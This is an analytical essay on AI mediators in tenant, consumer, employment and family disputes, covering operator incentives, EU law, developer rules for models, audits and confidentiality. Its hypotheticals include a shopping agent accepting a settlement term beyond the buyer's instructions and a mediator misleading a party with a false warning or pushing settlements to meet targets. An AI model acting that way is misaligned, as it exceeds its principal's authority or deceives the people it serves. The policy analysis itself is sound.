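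The mediator could also correct clear mistakes by either adviser. If the tenant's chatbot says moving out cancels the debt, the mediator should explain that it may not, as Wang and colleagues would want if the tenant had made the mistake alone. If the landlord's system misstates the notice period, the mediator should correct that too. The same rule applies to both sides, although it will help whoever has the worse adviser.

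A mediator who corrects a party's mistakes is still not representing that party. The law professor John Lande, writing in the same issue as De Palo, says a mediator's input is no substitute for advice from a party's own lawyer, who can assess the case and plan offers. A court that provides an AI mediator could also give every unrepresented party a good AI adviser, so the mediator would have less reason to coach anyone.

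### Evidence that would help

Much of the disagreement is about consequences, which researchers could test. A court could randomly assign eviction cases to three versions of an AI mediator. One would treat both sides alike, another would also explain the terms and the law, and the last would coach anyone without a lawyer. Researchers would need to record how many tenants stayed, what they paid, whether they understood the agreement a week later and whether they were still in their homes after a year.

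Researchers comparing a mediator that coaches tenants with one that treats both parties equally should assign cases to each version before the parties decide whether to take part. If landlords refuse the coaching version, the tenants who get coaching may do well while the whole group assigned to it does worse. If 40% of tenants would still be in their homes after a year under equal treatment, the researchers would need nearly 400 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Philadelphia's programme has mediated more than enough cases for such a trial.

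If explaining the terms led to better deals without driving landlords away, the objection that it takes sides would be much weaker. Coaching might present a harder choice, because it could get better terms for some tenants but leave others with no mediation. For floors and screening, researchers would also have to follow the people the mediator turned away and find out whether they were safer or better off a year later. Some of them, like Ana's clients, may have wanted the deal the mediator refused to write.

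## Who instructs the AI mediator and who holds it to account

Whoever builds an AI mediator, pays for it or orders people to use it decides whether it explains the law, coaches the weaker party or does neither. That choice is usually made before the dispute begins, and a tenant in a rent dispute, for example, has little say in it. A human mediator whose employer wants more settlements can refuse to push people into them, and the *Model Standards* require that refusal. *The Vanishing Third Party* (2025), an article from the University of Haifa, examines how software is taking over work that has relied heavily on people. When no professional is there to refuse, the parties depend more on what the operator wants.

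### A developer that sells to mediation providers

Dyspute.ai first planned to sell Adri, its AI mediator, directly to people in disputes. The company told LawNext that its best customers now seem to be mediation providers, such as community mediation centres, that want a cheaper option alongside their human mediators. A provider creates the case, invites the parties and follows progress on a dashboard, so staff can step in if a case stalls.

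The dashboard also shows staff each party's detailed intake answers and reasons for rejecting a proposal, both hidden from the other party. Dyspute.ai says it makes clear to users what Adri will share with the other side and what it will keep confidential. But a tenant who tells Adri "I'd take less, I need the money by Friday" may not realise that the provider's staff can read it. This matters much more if the provider gets its income from landlords than if it is independent, when it matters little.

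Dyspute.ai has also arranged to be the default mediator in contract templates that 9to5 Docs supplies to startups. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to arbitration with another company, New Era ADR. A startup that adopts the template chooses the mediator for everyone who signs. The startup may use the clause in 50 contracts, while each contractor signs one and probably gives the clause little thought.

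Dyspute.ai charges a base price of $299 per mediation rather than a share of the settlement, so it earns no more from a larger deal. Its income still depends on repeat business from providers and template publishers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people in the dispute.

Renee Jackson, the founder, said the company trained Adri to prevent bias and instructed it to disregard demographic and socioeconomic information. Similar instructions made GPT-4.1's individual answers worse in Christian and Mazor's tests, which is a reason to check Adri's results. An AI mediator that disregards income might also miss that a tenant can't afford the payment plan it proposes.

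### A platform for shops, customers and their AI agents

On 4 December 2026, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform that it says lets businesses, customers and AI agents resolve disputes through mutual agreement and mediation. On any such platform, the business is likely to choose the service and the customer to go along with that choice.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 disputes a year and can choose between two platforms. Customers with similar claims receive an average refund of $40 on one and $30 on the other. Switching to the second saves the shop $100,000 a year, and its customers can't reverse the choice. If shops keep the platform that costs them less, the one with lower refunds will grow, even if neither deliberately favours shops. A shop that depends on returning customers has a reason to pay more, but a seller of one-off purchases has only a weak one.

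Operators seldom publish much that helps their clients' opponents. Jupitice (2026), an Indian company with an AI-powered platform, says it has resolved more than 116,000 cases and held more than 80,000 hearings for clients, with a network of over 3,000 arbitrators and conciliators. These totals don't show how many people agreed to the result, how many had an arbitrator impose it, or how the clients' opponents did.

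AI agents can also make it unclear whether a party has agreed to a settlement. Suppose the jersey buyer tells a shopping agent to get the money back. The shop's agent offers $60 if the buyer takes down their review, and the buyer's agent accepts within seconds. The buyer authorised the agent to recover money but never discussed removing a review that warns other customers. Fiss had the same worry about executives who settle on behalf of shareholders. A platform could reduce the problem by asking the person to confirm any term that goes beyond the agent's instructions, though this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

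### A tool for managers

Reso, a company in Wellington, launched an AI platform for employment disputes in September 2026. *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the platform assesses personal grievances, disciplinary processes, restructuring and dismissal claims, then suggests next steps and drafts messages. The company says the system relies on a closed collection of New Zealand employment law and checks citations against the original judgments. The company also cites a 39% rise in applications to the country's Employment Relations Authority over two years, to 2,745 in 2024.

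Reso describes a tool that advises one side, although it calls this dispute resolution. Its co-founder, the litigator James Wollerman, said the tool gives employers "a clear, upfront view of their legal position". Employers are entitled to advice, and good advice may lead them to settle a strong claim early instead of fighting it. Lagonsin mentions no version for employees and doesn't say whether employees learn that their employer is using the tool.

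A tool built to assess the employer's legal position causes problems if a manager uses it while acting as a neutral. Human resources staff often help two colleagues settle a quarrel. If one says the other bullied her, the tool might recommend whatever reduces the risk of a claim, such as moving the person who complained. Both colleagues would think they were talking to a mediator. The manager should either tell them that the advice comes from a system designed to serve the employer or not use the system in the conversation.

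The company's success would also be hard to interpret, because fewer formal filings could mean either that employers were fixing problems sooner or that employees were giving up after receiving a confident letter full of accurate citations.

### A court

National Magazine's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* proposes a public system that nobody has yet built in full. Canada's civil courts had more than 278,500 active family cases last year, and by some counts up to 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. Under the proposal, legislation would make AI mediation a step in every family proceeding, but a judge would decide when it applied, and urgent matters would go straight to court.

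Each spouse would first give sworn information alone and go through safety screening. The system would then record what they already agreed on. For each remaining question, it would explain the law and give both spouses the same estimate of what a court would do, so it couldn't inform only the spouse whom the estimate would make more generous. A human supervisor would watch for coercion. If either spouse raised a safety concern, the mediation would stop, and that spouse would decide whether to resume.

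The spouses would know far more about this mediator than an employee knows about a manager's software. The proposal also calls for public audits broken down by gender, income and region.

Its funding is less reassuring. The service would be free to families, and the savings in court time would pay for it. If each settlement saved the court $2,000 and the system cost $1 million a year, it would need 500 settlements that wouldn't otherwise have happened to break even. If it reached only 450, its managers would have a reason to make it push harder for settlement, whatever the spouses preferred. Cutting the subsidy is also a real danger. According to National Magazine, a Dutch system produced sound agreements but closed when it lost public support and had to fund itself.

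Recording agreements one issue at a time can also prevent a trade between issues. In the jersey dispute, the seller might agree to a full refund expecting the buyer to remove their review. If the software made the refund final first, the buyer would lose 14 points by removing the review and would want something in return. The seller would probably have to remove the other review too, and end up with 45.4 points instead of 61.1. A spouse who agrees to a parenting schedule before discussing the pension could make the same mistake. The system should treat early agreements as provisional until the parties have settled every issue.

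If the talks failed, a judge would take over with the full record of what the couple had agreed and what remained in dispute, so they would not have to start again. But if the record included offers, a parent might avoid suggesting fewer weekends with the children for fear that the judge would take it as a sign of indifference.

### Rules for the underlying models

A company that builds an AI mediator on another developer's model also takes on that developer's rules. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude, distinguishes principals, the people Claude acts for, from everyone else. Both the company that builds a product on Claude and the product's users are principals. The company can limit how Claude helps users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. The other party in a negotiation is not a principal, and Claude should be honest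 and considerate towards them without representing their interests.

The jersey buyer's protection would therefore depend on how the shop set up the system, which the buyer might not be able to tell from the chat window. If buyer and seller both used it as a mediator, both would be users, but if the shop's staff used Claude to write to the buyer, the buyer would be the other party in a negotiation.

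Anthropic also allows for several users at once and lets the company running the product set priorities among them. Its example is a project where one user is in charge of design and another of resources. That approach works when people have different responsibilities, but it doesn't determine whether the buyer should get $75. The document does compare Claude to a mediator, in a passage about serving people across moral and political divides.

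OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions, with OpenAI's rules first, then the application developer's, then the user's. A court or a shop that builds a mediator could therefore decide what it should aim for, within OpenAI's limits. A buyer and a seller using the same mediator would rank equally as users, so the ranking alone wouldn't resolve a conflict between them.

Both companies' rules protect the parties' consent more than they protect fairness. They limit deception but largely let the operator choose between a fair outcome and a quick settlement. They also describe how the developers intend a model to behave, and a model may not always behave that way.

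### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying a dispute resolution system as high-risk: a dispute resolution body uses it in a procedure whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and its purpose is to help that body research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts.

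An AI system that helps an arbitrator reach a binding award would normally meet both conditions. Most AI mediators would not, because the draft excludes procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. However, a scheme still counts if its result binds only the trader, and parties to a mediation can sometimes have their agreement made enforceable like a judgment. The European Commission leaves legal effects to be decided case by case under national law.

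The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the legal effect of a settlement. A buyer who accepts $10 to settle a claim has usually lost the right to sue for the rest, even if no court ever sees the agreement. The Commission's reasoning is stronger before anyone signs, since the buyer can still refuse, but an inaccurate estimate from the mediator may lead the buyer to accept.

The second condition could also lead a developer trying to avoid the Act's duties to remove the legal explanation from a product and keep the proposed figure. A system that proposes a figure without assessing the law, as Adri does, is less likely to count as high-risk than one that explains what a court would probably decide. Yet people in Wissler's study of civil cases reacted better to an evaluation than to a recommended settlement.

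Adding a human doesn't by itself change the classification, and the European Commission would assess linked components together if their joint output influences a decision. The rules could therefore cover a mediator that passed its assessment of a case to an AI arbitrator, as well as the arbitrator. They could also cover a court's mediation system if its estimates reached the judge. The Commission excludes court chatbots that only explain procedures, documents and deadlines.

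The Act's category for courts and dispute resolution does not cover tools that the parties or their lawyers use for themselves. An equivalent of Reso sold in Europe might still be high-risk under the separate category for managing workers.

Even for systems that qualify as high-risk, the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. The high-risk rules mainly protect fairness by aiming to reduce bias, error and opacity where a result is imposed. They offer little to someone deciding whether to accept an AI mediator's proposal.

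### Consumer disputes in the EU

A newer law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. It revises the rules for bodies that handle disputes between consumers and traders. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it should tell the parties in advance and let them have a person from that body review the outcome. The reviewer must have the necessary expertise and be independent and impartial. Conventus Law's *The New Alternative Dispute Resolution Framework* describes both the notice and the possibility of review as requirements.

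The notice protects consent, and the review gives some protection against an unfair result. Both apply to simple rule-based software as well as AI, so a company can't avoid them by arguing that its software isn't AI. Purely administrative or technical tasks are exempt.

It is less clear how the review would work in mediation. Decision-making here includes actions that influence the outcome, which could reasonably cover an AI mediator's proposals. But suppose the jersey buyer accepts $30, signs, and then asks for a review. If the reviewer thinks $60 would have been fairer, the seller can object that they already had a deal. A review would be more useful before the buyer signs, when it wouldn't risk undoing an agreement.

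Other parts of the directive serve efficiency. Traders in the EU generally have 20 working days to say whether they will take part, or up to 30 in complex or exceptional cases. Member states should allow dispute bodies to bundle similar cases, such as passengers' claims after mass flight cancellations, provided consumers know and can decide whether to take part. Bundling can also help fairness, since people with the same complaint are more likely to get the same answer.

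Dispute bodies need to publish activity reports only every two years instead of every year, unless a member state sets a shorter period. The longer interval is meant to save costs, but a developer might replace the model behind an AI mediator several times in that time. The public might not learn that one version gave poor results until long after the operator had switched it off.

### Guidance from professional bodies

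The American Arbitration Association helped write the *Model Standards* and now has a commercial interest in AI. LawNext reports that it recently launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced an AI initiative in which leading arbitrators and mediators address emerging issues in dispute resolution. Its experience running the AI arbitrator should help it give practical guidance. But other bodies have good reason to review that guidance, because strict rules could raise the association's own costs.

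The clearest professional rule for mediators is the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' rule that family mediators obtain informed consent before using AI. It protects consent but does not specify which outcome the AI should aim for. The American Bar Association's advice to lawyer-mediators not to tell a party that a deal is in its best interest also protects consent. People could easily mistake an AI mediator that sounds warm and knows the law for their own lawyer.

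In Britain, Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports a warning about using AI for decisions in a divorce. Supporters of the Canadian proposal have a similar worry, since people without lawyers already consult consumer chatbots, but they argue that a court's system, limited to verified legal sources, would be safer. The two positions are compatible if the court's system is more accurate, which a pilot could test.

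A human mediator who breaks a professional code may lose work or membership. Those penalties can't deter an AI mediator, which has no career to lose, so the code's duties would have to fall on a person or company, such as the provider that chose the system and can stop using it.

### What the parties should know

Parties should be told who pays for an AI mediator, how it is judged and what it will not tell them, as well as that it is an AI. An honest notice from a retailer's platform might read: "The shop pays for this service. We judge it by how many disputes end in agreement. It will not tell you whether an offer is lower than a court might award." Many buyers would still go ahead because they want a quick answer, but some would look for advice first.

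The notice should describe the mediator's written instructions, what the developer rewarded in training, and how the developer chooses between versions, because any of these can set the target. Operators may object that publishing all this would help people manipulate the mediator. They could publish the target and the measure of success, and show the detailed instructions only to an auditor.

### Records by type of party

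A settlement rate can't show who benefits. Suppose a platform handles 1,000 disputes in which the buyer's claim is worth about $30 after costs.

| Seller | Disputes | Settled | Average refund when settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the platform often | 600 | 80% | $20 |
| Uses it rarely | 400 | 80% | $35 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | $26 |

Buyers who face a frequent user, a typical repeat player, get $15 less than other buyers, even though the bottom row looks respectable. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, frequent sellers may write clearer listings and so face weaker claims. To find out, someone would have to estimate the strength of each claim without knowing whether the seller was a frequent user. The records should also include people who left without a deal, since a mediator could improve its average refund by driving away everyone with a difficult case.

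Courts could require these records as a condition of using a product. Private platforms have less reason to volunteer them, especially if customers could learn from the figures that the shop's chosen mediator saves the shop money.

### A person who can change something

Referring a case to a human helps only if that person has the time and authority to act. If each of Canada's 278,500 active family cases took an hour of supervision, the courts would need about 155 full-time supervisors. That is a modest number for a national system, although hard cases would take much longer than an hour. In a dispute over a $75 jersey, an hour of supervision is too expensive, but ten minutes at $30 an hour would cost $5. A platform could afford a ten-minute review whenever a party asked for one, and could also check a random sample of the other cases.

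The reviewer shouldn't depend on the shop for work or have a settlement quota. The reviewer also needs to see what the mediator told each side, since a proposal can look reasonable even when a false warning led one party to accept it.

### Confidentiality and audit

Confidentiality makes it difficult to hold an AI mediator to account. People speak frankly in a private caucus because the other side won't hear, but an auditor checking whether the mediator misled someone needs to read those messages. Deleting them all to protect the parties' privacy would also shield the operator from scrutiny.

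Rerunning invented disputes with the parties swapped needs no private data, but it won't show how the mediator treats a frightened or exhausted person in a real case. An independent auditor could check this by reading a random sample of real conversations, with the names removed and under a duty of confidentiality. The operator shouldn't choose the sample, and the parties would need to know about the audit before they started talking.

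The Canadian proposal would keep family data in a trust run by the court, with contractors who never handle a family's file. That is safer than leaving the data with a company that might want to reuse it, but publishing results by gender, income and region could still expose people. Two genders, five income bands and ten regions make 100 groups. A pilot with 400 couples would average eight people per group, and some groups might contain only one or two people whom their neighbours could recognise. The court could publish broader groups at first and give the detailed figures only to the auditor until more families had used the system.
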